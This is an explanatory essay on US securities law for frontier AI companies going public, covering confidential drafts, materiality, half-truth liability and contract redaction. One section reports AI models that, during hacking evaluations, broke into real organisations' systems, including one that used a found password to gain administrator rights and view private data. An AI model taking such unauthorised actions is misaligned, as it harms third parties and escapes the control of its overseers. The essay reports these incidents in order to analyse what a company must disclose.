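# What a Frontier AI Company May Keep Out of Its Prospectus: Redacted Contracts, Trade Secrets and Security Limits

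## What a prospectus is for and why AI companies want to withhold parts of it

A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential buyers of its shares. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 requires this disclosure. Before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The prospectus is the main part of that filing. Congress passed the Act after the crash of 1929 to reduce the advantage that sellers of shares have over buyers, who know far less about the company.

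In 2026 this requirement reached the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sold shares to the US public that year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has taken the first formal step towards doing so. All three hold information that investors want, but that rivals, foreign intelligence services and criminals want too. US law lets the companies withhold some of it, within limits that depend on the kind of secret.

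### How a US share offering works

A US company going public normally files its registration statement on Form S-1. Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what a company must disclose outside its financial statements, determines most of the form's content. Item 101 requires a description of the business, Item 105 the main risks, Item 303 management's explanation of the results, and Item 601 the exhibits.

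Exhibits are documents that the company files along with the prospectus, such as its charter and its most important contracts. The prospectus summarises a big supply contract in a paragraph or two, and the exhibit is the contract itself. Anyone can read both on EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. A company that leaves text out of a filed contract must mark the gap, so readers can see that something is missing, but nothing in a prospectus marks where the company has left out a fact.

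On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic left the price and number of shares blank and warned that the preliminary prospectus was incomplete and might change. It also included a standard clause that delays when the registration statement becomes effective, which is when the company may legally start selling shares. Without that clause, the statement would take effect automatically 20 days after filing, even if the SEC's staff had not finished reviewing it. The delay lets the staff send comments and the company amend the statement until the staff have no more questions.

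The staff ask only about disclosure, not whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the required warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling buyers otherwise is a crime. Some US states also review the merits of an offering, but the law firm Foley explains that federal law exempts exchange-listed shares from state registration. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, so no federal or state official decided whether its shares were worth the price. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed extending this exemption to every registered offering, as part of a larger package. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues (2026) write in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that the package could be the most significant reform of share offerings in over 20 years.

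Buyers depend on what the company tells them and on their right to sue if it misleads them. According to the law firm Venable (2026), Section 11 of the Securities Act creates liability for material misstatements or omissions in the registration statement, and Section 12(a)(2) does so for materially deficient prospectuses. "Material" means, roughly, substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Under Section 11, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). A company that withholds material information to keep it from rivals may therefore owe its shareholders damages.

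### Three meanings of "confidential"

In a share offering the word "confidential" covers three separate practices, which are easy to confuse.

In a confidential submission, a company sends the SEC a draft of its whole registration statement for review before the public can see it. The entire draft stays private, but normally only for some months.

Redaction leaves marked passages out of an exhibit, usually a contract, that is otherwise public. Those passages can stay hidden for years, and the company does not have to ask the SEC before omitting them.

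The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Under the SEC's Rule 83, a company can ask the SEC not to release a letter or other document in the agency's files in response to such a request. Investors would not ordinarily receive these documents anyway.

Rule 83 can also matter for confidential submissions, because a draft registration statement is a record in the SEC's files. Smaller companies that use the route Congress created for them need no Rule 83 request to protect a draft, according to the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015). Larger companies have a weaker guarantee. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) advises them to consider Rule 83, and cites the Freedom of Information Act exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The staff repeated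 the reminder in March 2025, as the law firm Cooley (2025) noted, and promised to keep drafts confidential as far as the law allows.

### How a company submits a draft out of public view

The SEC's nonpublic review of draft registration statements is fairly new. Historically, a company had to file its first registration statement and every amendment publicly, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). Competitors could read how the company described its business, and see how it revised that description, before the company knew whether it would sell any shares. If the offering failed, the company had disclosed the information without raising any money.

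Congress changed this in 2012 with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which let "emerging growth companies" submit drafts for non-public review. To qualify, a company must now have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. In 2017 the SEC's staff offered a similar option to companies of any size, according to the staff announcement quoted in Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025).

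Anthropic must have relied on an SEC staff policy rather than a statute for the non-public review of its IPO, the largest on record. It left the "emerging growth company" box on its Form S-1 blank, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, well over the ceiling for that status. In the 2017 text of the policy, the staff reserved the right to limit or end it.

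On 3 March 2025 the staff widened the policy again. Fried Frank (2025), another law firm, sets out the changes:

- A company can now submit a draft for any later share offering, however long it has been public. Previously the option lapsed twelve months after its first registration took effect.
- The policy now covers all initial registrations under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the law that governs companies once their shares trade. A company uses these to register a class of shares without necessarily selling any.
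- It also covers more mergers in which a private company goes public by combining with a listed shell company.
- The first draft may omit the names of the underwriters.

Only the last of these made a difference to companies preparing an IPO, and the difference was small because the names must appear in later drafts. The rest mostly helps companies that are already public, though they get less confidentiality than an IPO company does. They may keep only the first draft for a later offering confidential, and must respond to staff comments on it with a public filing.

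A draft is supposed to be substantially complete, with audited accounts and exhibits, but it is not legally a "filing". According to the SEC staff's answers on the JOBS Act, which companies on the 2017 route also follow for procedure, the draft needs no signatures or auditor consent, and the company pays no fee until it files publicly. Announcements of confidential submissions are short because a draft does not free the company to start offering shares to the general public. In its notice of 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed little more than that it had submitted a draft and had not set a price or number of shares.

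The secrecy ends when the company publicly files its registration statement, which it must do at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which management pitches the shares to investors. If it holds no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the date on which it wants the statement to become effective. Fried Frank confirms that the March 2025 changes left this rule alone for IPOs. The company must also publish every draft it submitted. Readers can then compare the versions to see what the company added, cut or reworded during the staff's review.

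The SEC staff release their comment letters, which contain their questions, along with the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration statement becomes effective. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the earliest release would be in mid-December. People who bought at the IPO price had to decide before they could read the reviewers' concerns.

Large institutions can hear from a company well before the public does, because the law allows "test-the-waters" meetings with them before any public filing. SEC staff do not count these meetings as a road show when they apply the 15-day rule to emerging growth companies, and in 2019 the SEC opened the meetings to companies of every size. The system also benefits companies that change their minds. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, one attraction of draft review is that a company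 can withdraw its draft if markets stall and avoid the public stigma of a failed offering. Since the company has to publish its drafts only if the offering goes ahead, the drafts of an abandoned offering may never become public.

If an offering goes ahead, confidential submission does little more than delay disclosure. The company can choose when rivals and the press first read its figures, but it gains no right to leave anything out of the prospectus that investors eventually receive.

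### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, went public first. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported on 11 June that the offering had raised a record $75 billion.

Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June and, as Anthropic (2026) announced, filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October. It filed an amendment on 2 November. The company first set a price range of $70 to $78 a share but sold at $83, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). By the close the shares had fallen to just over $97. Existing holders supplied about 24 million of the 980 million shares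 sold, so roughly $2 billion of the total went to them rather than to the company.

The SEC's staff had some version of the document for 147 days before the public saw it, and the public then had 24 days before trading opened. That met the 15-day rule, which allowed a road show from 10 November, but investors had a lot to take in. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, much of it from a one-off charge, as Stan notes. Its shareholders' votes also count for less than usual, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, and a single share held by a company of the co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

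OpenAI announced its own draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. AP's *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it* (2026) takes its title from the company's statement. OpenAI added that it had not settled the timing and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. It had not yet publicly disclosed how much money it was making. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI now expects its IPO in the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. The draft has now been out of public view for about six months, and the 15-day rule will not require OpenAI to publish it until the company schedules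 a road show.

### Who else reads a prospectus

When a company raises money privately, it can ask each investor to sign a confidentiality agreement before showing its books. In a public offering, the prospectus is posted on EDGAR, where anyone can read it, including pension funds, rival laboratories and foreign intelligence officers. Frontier AI companies have reason to worry that what they disclose could help competitors, harm national security, or help someone cause the dangers it describes.

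Every company that goes public worries about what its prospectus will reveal to competitors. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months, according to Ortutay. Investors need those totals because the company has to find the money. A rival would care more about the terms of the deals, such as the price of a unit of computing or the conditions for cancelling, since it may be bargaining with the same suppliers. Training methods are also sensitive for competitive reasons, and the model weights are the most sensitive of all, because anyone who copies these learned numbers has the trained model.

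Investors want to know what they are buying, but part of what they are buying is an advantage that would shrink if everyone knew about it. A shareholder can therefore reasonably prefer that the company keep a training method to itself. But management decides what counts as sensitive, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a contract term was withheld because it would help a rival or because it would embarrass management.

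National security is a different reason for withholding information, because the company may have no choice. If it does classified work for the government, the law forbids it to publish the details, even if investors want them. Secrecy benefits the country as a whole by keeping the details from foreign states, but it leaves shareholders less informed, which could harm them seriously if a classified contract accounts for much of the company's revenue or risk.

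The reason most specific to frontier AI companies is that disclosure could help people misuse their models. Item 105 requires a company to describe what could go wrong, which for these companies includes people using their models to break into computer networks or make weapons. Investors learn little from a vague warning, but one that explained how someone had got past a model's safeguards might show the next attacker what to try. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the company and its shareholders.

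Anthropic has a legal reason to take such people into account. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose stated in its charter. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, the Securities Act has no exemption for public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors could conclude that the charter supports withholding a dangerous detail and still be sued by investors who say they needed to know it.

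## Materiality and half-truths: what no claim of secrecy excuses

A company cannot defend a misleading prospectus by showing that it had a good reason to keep the missing fact secret, because its motive is irrelevant to an omission claim. Investors who sue over an omission must show that the fact was material and that the company had to include it, either because an SEC rule requires it or because the prospectus would be misleading without it.

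### What makes a fact material

The standard definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC had asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC's voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the companies had left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC. The appeals court asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider those facts important. The Supreme Court found that test too easy to meet, because managers afraid of lawsuits would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, so a fact that investors already know from elsewhere may not be material.

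*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied this test to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, and adapted it to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then announced one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Since the talks might have failed, the Court had to decide when they became material. It held that this depends on the probability of the event, balanced against its magnitude for the company. A merger can be the most important thing that happens to a small company, so talks about one can be material while success is still doubtful.

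The Court also held that a need for secrecy in merger talks does not affect whether a fact is material, though it may affect whether the company must disclose it yet. A company with no duty to disclose can answer "no comment", but Basic had denied the talks.

### A 2% chance of losing $100 billion

Suppose that a hypothetical AI company worth $1 trillion faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion a year. That is 0.2% of the company's value, which looks too small to trouble an investor. But very different risks can have the same expected loss:

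| Risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Chance of it happening within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine cost | 100% | $2 billion (0.2% of value) | $2 billion | 100% |
| The accident | 2% | $100 billion (10%) | $2 billion | 18% |
| Ruin | 0.2% | $1 trillion (100%) | $2 billion | 2% |

Few investors would care about the first risk, but most would want to know about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of losing a tenth of the company's value within a decade, and about any real chance of losing everything.

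The yearly figure also understates the cost, because a share is a claim on profits in every future year. If the risk never changes and investors discount future losses at 8% a year, expected losses of $2 billion a year have a present value of $25 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.08), or 2.5% of the company's value.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what investors already believe. Disclosing a 2% risk would change little if they had assumed that figure all along. If they had assumed 0.2%, the company would be overvalued by about $22.5 billion on the same arithmetic.

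Nobody knows the probability to within a percentage point, since no company has a long record of such accidents. Shareholders may also have to bear most of the loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that insurers, perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

*Basic* gives no formula or threshold. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5% is unimportant, but the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. A court would probably treat the accident in this example as material despite its small expected loss.

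### What the law requires in a prospectus

Materiality does not by itself create a duty to disclose. For a prospectus, the duty comes mostly from the items in Regulation S-K, and two of them are broad enough to cover most bad news. Item 303 requires companies to disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Item 105 requires them to disclose the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. It discourages generic warnings that could apply to any company and requires a summary of no more than two pages if the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's risk section took up 93 pages of a 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

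A company can answer every disclosure item and still break the rules. Rule 408 also requires it to add any further material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading.

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, omits one that the rules required, or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must show their shares came from the registered offering, which becomes harder once unregistered shares trade alongside registered ones.

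Courts judge the registration statement as it stood when it became effective. Anthropic's became effective on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it set the price. The company could not rely on the version the press read in October if events had made it outdated by the effective date.

Section 11 limits damages to the offering price. Anthropic (2026) reported at the closing that it and its selling stockholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra allotment, so total damages could not exceed about $93.5 billion. Buyers could recover that much only if the shares became worthless because of the faults in the registration statement.

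Section 12(a)(2) lets a buyer return the shares to the seller and get the money back if the prospectus was misleading. The seller has a defence if it did not know of the fault and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Unlike section 11, section 12(a)(2) does not mention the omission of facts that the rules required, so it covers misleading statements but not complete silence.

A company going public also lacks a protection that established public companies have. In 1995 Congress shielded forecasts and other forward-looking statements from many private lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but it excluded statements made in IPOs. A similar doctrine developed by the courts still applies to IPOs, but it does not protect false statements about the past or present.

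### Pure omissions and half-truths

A company makes a pure omission when it says nothing on a subject, and tells a half-truth when its statement is accurate but leaves out what a reader needs to understand it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, Justice Sotomayor likened the difference to that between a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert.

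Macquarie owned terminals that stored No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy, high-sulphur fuel. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020, according to lawyers on Mondaq. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public reports. When it disclosed in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn of the threat, and that its silence was therefore fraud under Rule 10b-5(b).

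The Court unanimously disagreed. That part of the rule prohibits untrue statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so an omission violates it only if it distorts a statement. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, notes that the Court contrasted the rule with section 11(a), where Congress created a separate liability for omitting a material fact "required to be stated". Congress did not include those words in the law behind Rule 10b-5.

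Silence is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in a later annual report. Suppose that thieves have copied a company's model weights. If the company writes in either document that it protects its weights with strong security, it has told a half-truth, and investors can sue. If it writes nothing about their security, investors in the IPO can still sue under section 11, because Item 105 required the company to disclose the risk. Someone who buys a year later, after reading an annual report with the same omission, has no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The SEC could still act, since *Macquarie* did not affect its power to enforce its own disclosure rules.

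The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. The lawyers on Mondaq expected the ruling to have little effect on future cases, and investors can often find a statement that the omission made misleading, especially when a company publishes 93 pages of risks.

### Risks described as hypothetical after they have happened

Risk warnings can be half-truths. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in its annual report that such privacy failures could happen, and its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October.

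In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let the shareholders' main claims proceed. The court reasoned that warning that something could happen can mislead a reasonable investor if it has already happened. Fixing the software bug at issue did not make it immaterial, because the damage to users' trust and the scrutiny from regulators could continue after the fix. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

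Facebook had warned investors that other parties could misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. Facebook argued that it had warned of harm to its business, and that this harm had not yet occurred. A divided Ninth Circuit panel rejected the argument in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case and heard argument in November 2024, but then dismissed the appeal without deciding it. The SEC had already fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 over the same warnings.

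Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that readers do not take a risk warning as a report on the present. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit's stricter view would probably govern a suit against it in federal court there. The Alphabet and Facebook plaintiffs sued for fraud, so they had to allege that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it, but IPO investors suing a company under section 11 do not have to allege either.

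### Anthropic's testing incidents

Anthropic had a recent event of this kind to disclose. On 30 July 2026 it announced that three of its models, while being tested for hacking ability, had entered the computer systems of three real organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, and two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

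On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In September, Anthropic announced a fourth incident of the earlier kind, which CBS News covered in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026). Anthropic found the four by searching about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

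The October filing described these incidents in detail as past events. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told investors that four models had reached outside systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One had used a stored password it found to gain administrator rights on another party's system, where it changed settings and looked at a person's private data. Anthropic added that it had suspended some security tests, temporarily stopped some of its riskier training, and found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

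This avoids the mistake that Alphabet made. The detail about private data also shows why a company cannot simply copy old announcements into a prospectus. In July, Anthropic reported no evidence that the first three incidents exposed sensitive information. Radar Digital does not identify which of the four incidents involved the private data, but repeating the July statement without qualification in October could have misled investors.

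Anthropic also acknowledged in some of its general warnings that the harm had already happened. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It was less careful in a warning, quoted by Nolan, that misbehaviour by models used inside the company could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". By October, models had already done something close to that in tests. A court would read this warning together with the account of the incidents, which probably cures the hypothetical wording.

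The UK incident is a harder case, because Radar Digital's account of the filing does not mention it. The incident suggests that closing the connection in the misconfigured tests did not solve the problem, since nobody had left the UK connection open by mistake. A reader who knew only of the misconfigured tests might think the problem was solved. If Anthropic left the UK incident out, its best defence would be that the facts were already part of the total mix, because the institute and the company had both published them.

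The incidents could be material even though Anthropic reported no lasting harm and they involved only four evaluations among 481 million transcripts. A few cases can matter a great deal if they reveal a serious danger in a company's main product. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a drug company could not dismiss reports that its cold remedy had destroyed some users' sense of smell just because there were too few of them to be statistically significant.

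The incidents cost Anthropic little directly, but they are evidence about how likely a much worse incident is. In the worked example, evidence that raised the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 2% would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss, even if gathering it had cost nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its published estimate of misalignment risk and attributed the increase to the incidents. It is therefore hard to argue that investors had no use for information about them.

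### Disclose in general terms, wait, or do not sell

A company with a material secret can describe it in general terms, delay the offering until it can disclose the secret, or decide not to sell shares to the public. The case for limiting the company to these options is that it doesn't have to sell. If it withholds something that it knows would lower the price, buyers overpay and the company keeps the difference. The company may have a good reason not to publish the fact, but that doesn't justify taking buyers' money in the meantime.

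Company insiders must disclose material information or refrain from trading. In *Shaw v. Digital Equipment* (1996), the First Circuit compared a company selling its own shares to such an insider. The argument for disclosure is weaker when the news is good, because buyers lose nothing if a company hides a breakthrough, though existing holders who sell in the offering might.

A company must generally disclose material facts even if it wants to keep them secret. It may omit a material fact that no item requires if the omission misleads nobody, but Items 105 and 303 keep this exception narrow. Similarly, it may redact only immaterial terms from its contracts. If the law forbids a company to publish a material fact because it is classified, its only options may be to delay the offering or stay private.

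Waiting to go public works for secrets that expire, such as a security flaw that engineers can fix in a month, but it is expensive for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year for computing power. A company that stays private can share secrets with investors under confidentiality agreements instead of publishing them, but the law against fraud also covers private sales of securities.

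Most companies will therefore prefer general terms, which can mislead as badly as silence. "Our safeguards have been circumvented" is true of a company whose chatbot once swore at a customer and of one whose model helped someone build a weapon. Investors cannot tell which is meant and are likely to assume something ordinary, particularly when the sentence sits among 93 pages of other warnings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this happened with Anthropic's filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". General wording also suits managers who want to hide an embarrassment, since they can later claim they gave a warning.

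A company can be vague about how something happened without being vague about what it means for the business. Investors need to know whether the event has occurred, roughly how large the loss could be, and whether the problem continues, while an attacker or a rival mostly wants the method. A fair test is whether someone who knew the whole secret would expect the published version to give investors roughly the right idea of how likely a loss is and how large it could be. The word "circumvented" fails that test if the company knows of a near-catastrophe.

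One disclosure in Anthropic's filing is only partly adequate. The company revealed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. As Radar Digital points out, it did not name the model, date the delay, or say whether the launch was also delayed. A thief might have used the date, and investors did not need the model's name. But a delayed launch affects revenue, and a company could usually disclose one without describing its defences.

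Sometimes a company cannot disclose an effect without revealing the method behind it. If it has found a flaw in widely used software, even a vague announcement may show attackers where to look. A description general enough to be safe would then be too empty to be honest, so the company should postpone the sale until it can fix the flaw.

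## How a company may black out parts of its contracts

Contracts are the main part of a registration statement that a company may openly redact. It may redact only the copy filed as an exhibit, so it must still tell investors in the prospectus whatever is material about the deal. Many large contracts are never filed as exhibits, so a company first has to work out which ones it must file.

### Which contracts a company must file

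Item 601(b)(10), in the SEC's *Subpart 229.600*, requires a company to file every material contract that it made outside the ordinary course of business and still has to perform, at least in part. A company filing its first registration statement must also file any such contract from the previous two years, even if both sides have fully performed it. The company or a subsidiary normally has to be a party. An AI company therefore does not have to file a loan agreement between its chip supplier and the supplier's bank, even if a default by the supplier would leave the AI company without its chips.

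The exception for ordinary business is wide. A contract falls within it if contracts of that kind usually accompany the company's type of business. For a frontier AI company, that describes renting computing power, buying chips, licensing training data and selling access to models. Size alone does not make a contract extraordinary. But a company must still file four kinds of ordinary contract, unless they are immaterial in amount or significance:

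- contracts with directors, officers, promoters, voting trustees, underwriters or shareholders named in the registration statement, except for trades in current assets at a market price
- contracts on which the business substantially depends, such as one for the major part of its supplies or sales, or a licence for a patent or trade secret that it cannot do without
- contracts to buy or sell property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets
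- material leases of property that the registration statement describes.

The rule on named shareholders matters because cloud companies and chipmakers have invested in the AI companies that buy from them. A registration statement must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. If a supplier owns that much, the AI company cannot rely on the ordinary-course exception for a custom computing deal with it.

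The rule on dependence leaves more room for argument. A company that gets 60% of its computing power from one supplier clearly has to file that contract. A company that gets 20% from each of five suppliers can argue that it does not substantially depend on any of them, and investors may then see the total cost in the prospectus but none of the contract terms. Some of this difference in disclosure is justified, because losing one supplier would hurt the second company less. But if all five contracts let the supplier demand cash when the company's revenue falls, the company could face all five demands in the same month.

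### How redaction works

A company may black out a term in a filed contract if the term is not material and the company "customarily and actually" treats it as private or confidential. The company needs no permission to do this, as the law firm Skadden (2024) explains.

A company can file a contract because it is material and still leave out parts that it considers immaterial. A 150-page supply agreement, for example, may be material because of a handful of clauses, and investors can do without its invoicing procedures. The company has to judge each term separately, by the same standard of materiality that applies to the rest of the registration statement.

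The privacy condition depends on what the company has done. A company that has given a price to analysts or printed it in a press release does not treat the price as private. Companies also reveal secrets by accident. *Confidential Treatment Requests* (1997), guidance that the SEC's staff have since replaced, describes companies that deleted a price from one page but left it on another, and companies whose contract partner had published the term.

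A company that redacts a contract should note in the exhibit index that it has omitted part of it. The first page of the exhibit must state prominently that the company has left out information that is both immaterial and of a type it treats as private. The company must also put brackets wherever text is missing. Item 601 does not require the company to disclose how much text each pair of brackets replaces, which could be a single number or a whole paragraph.

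The first-page statement carries legal risk. Exhibits are part of the registration statement, so section 11 of the Securities Act applies to them. If a court decides that a hidden term was material, the company has omitted a required fact and wrongly told investors that the omission did not matter. The company could reply that materiality is a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. That defence would help the company with the first-page statement, but it would not excuse leaving out the term.

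The SEC's staff can ask for the unredacted contract and the company's analysis of why each redacted term is immaterial and private, and the company must respond promptly. If the analysis does not adequately support a redaction, the staff can require the company to refile the exhibit with the text restored. The staff return or destroy the contract and analysis afterwards if the company follows the right procedure.

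Two other exceptions allow omissions from any kind of exhibit. A company can leave out a schedule or similar attachment if it has disclosed any material information in it elsewhere, but it must list what it omitted. It can also remove personal details, such as home addresses and bank account numbers, if publishing them would clearly invade someone's privacy.

### From the 1933 Act to the present rule

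Companies have been able to withhold some contract terms since the U.S. Securities Act of 1933. Schedule A of the Act, which lists what a registration statement must contain, required a copy of every material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. Under a proviso in paragraph 30, a company did not have to disclose a portion of a contract if the Commission determined that disclosure "would impair the value of the contract" and that investors did not need it for their protection. "The Commission" meant the Federal Trade Commission until Congress created the SEC in 1934.

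The proviso applied only to the copy of the contract. Under paragraph 24, the company still had to give the date, the parties and the general effect of every such contract.

For decades, companies had to apply to the SEC before they could black out any part of a contract. Applications rose from about 540 in fiscal 1992 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 1996. Many were so poor that the SEC's staff issued Staff Legal Bulletin No. 1 on 28 February 1997. They added an addendum, Bulletin 1A, on 11 July 2001. The staff told companies to remove only the words and phrases whose disclosure would cause competitive harm. They also warned that a promise between the parties to keep a contract secret was not enough to justify hiding it.

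Until 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC before redacting a material contract. Congress told the SEC in 2015 to simplify Regulation S-K, and the SEC adopted *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* on 20 March 2019. From 2 April 2019, a company could redact a material contract without applying first if the omitted text was not material and publishing it would likely cause the company competitive harm.

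The reference to competitive harm came from case law on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. Since a 1974 appeals court decision, *National Parks v. Morton*, judges had generally treated information as "confidential" only if releasing it would likely cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information.

The Supreme Court rejected the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* on 24 June 2019, less than three months after the SEC's new rule took effect. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. The majority held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually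 treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it private. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

The SEC then changed its own rule to match. Its amendments of 2 November 2020 replaced the competitive harm requirement with the present one, that the company customarily and actually keeps the information private, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*.

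Since the change, a company can hide an immaterial term even if publishing it would do no harm, including one that is merely embarrassing. A company that routinely keeps all its contracts secret meets the privacy condition almost automatically. In 1933 Congress allowed a company to omit contract text only if a regulator approved the omission, publication would damage the contract, and investors did not need the text. Only the last of these conditions still limits a company that redacts under Item 601. The SEC's legal basis for dropping the other two is probably the broad power to grant exemptions by rule that Congress gave it in 1996.

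### Asking the SEC first

A company can still apply for a confidential treatment order, under Rule 406 for filings such as a registration statement or under Rule 24b-2 for later reports. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) contains the current instructions. It replaced the two bulletins, and the staff updated it in January 2024.

The company files the contract publicly with the secret passages removed and marked, and sends a paper application to the SEC's Secretary. The application contains a full copy of the contract with the confidential passages identified. It must also:

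- name the Freedom of Information Act exemption that the company relies on, and analyse how it applies
- justify the length of time for which the company wants secrecy
- explain in detail why investors do not need the information
- consent to the SEC sharing it with other agencies and with Congress.

The staff review every application and call the company with any questions. They can grant the application, deny it, or let the company withdraw it. If they deny it, the company can appeal to the Commission. The staff publish the order granting or denying the application alongside the company's other filings. The redacted text stays confidential while the application is pending.

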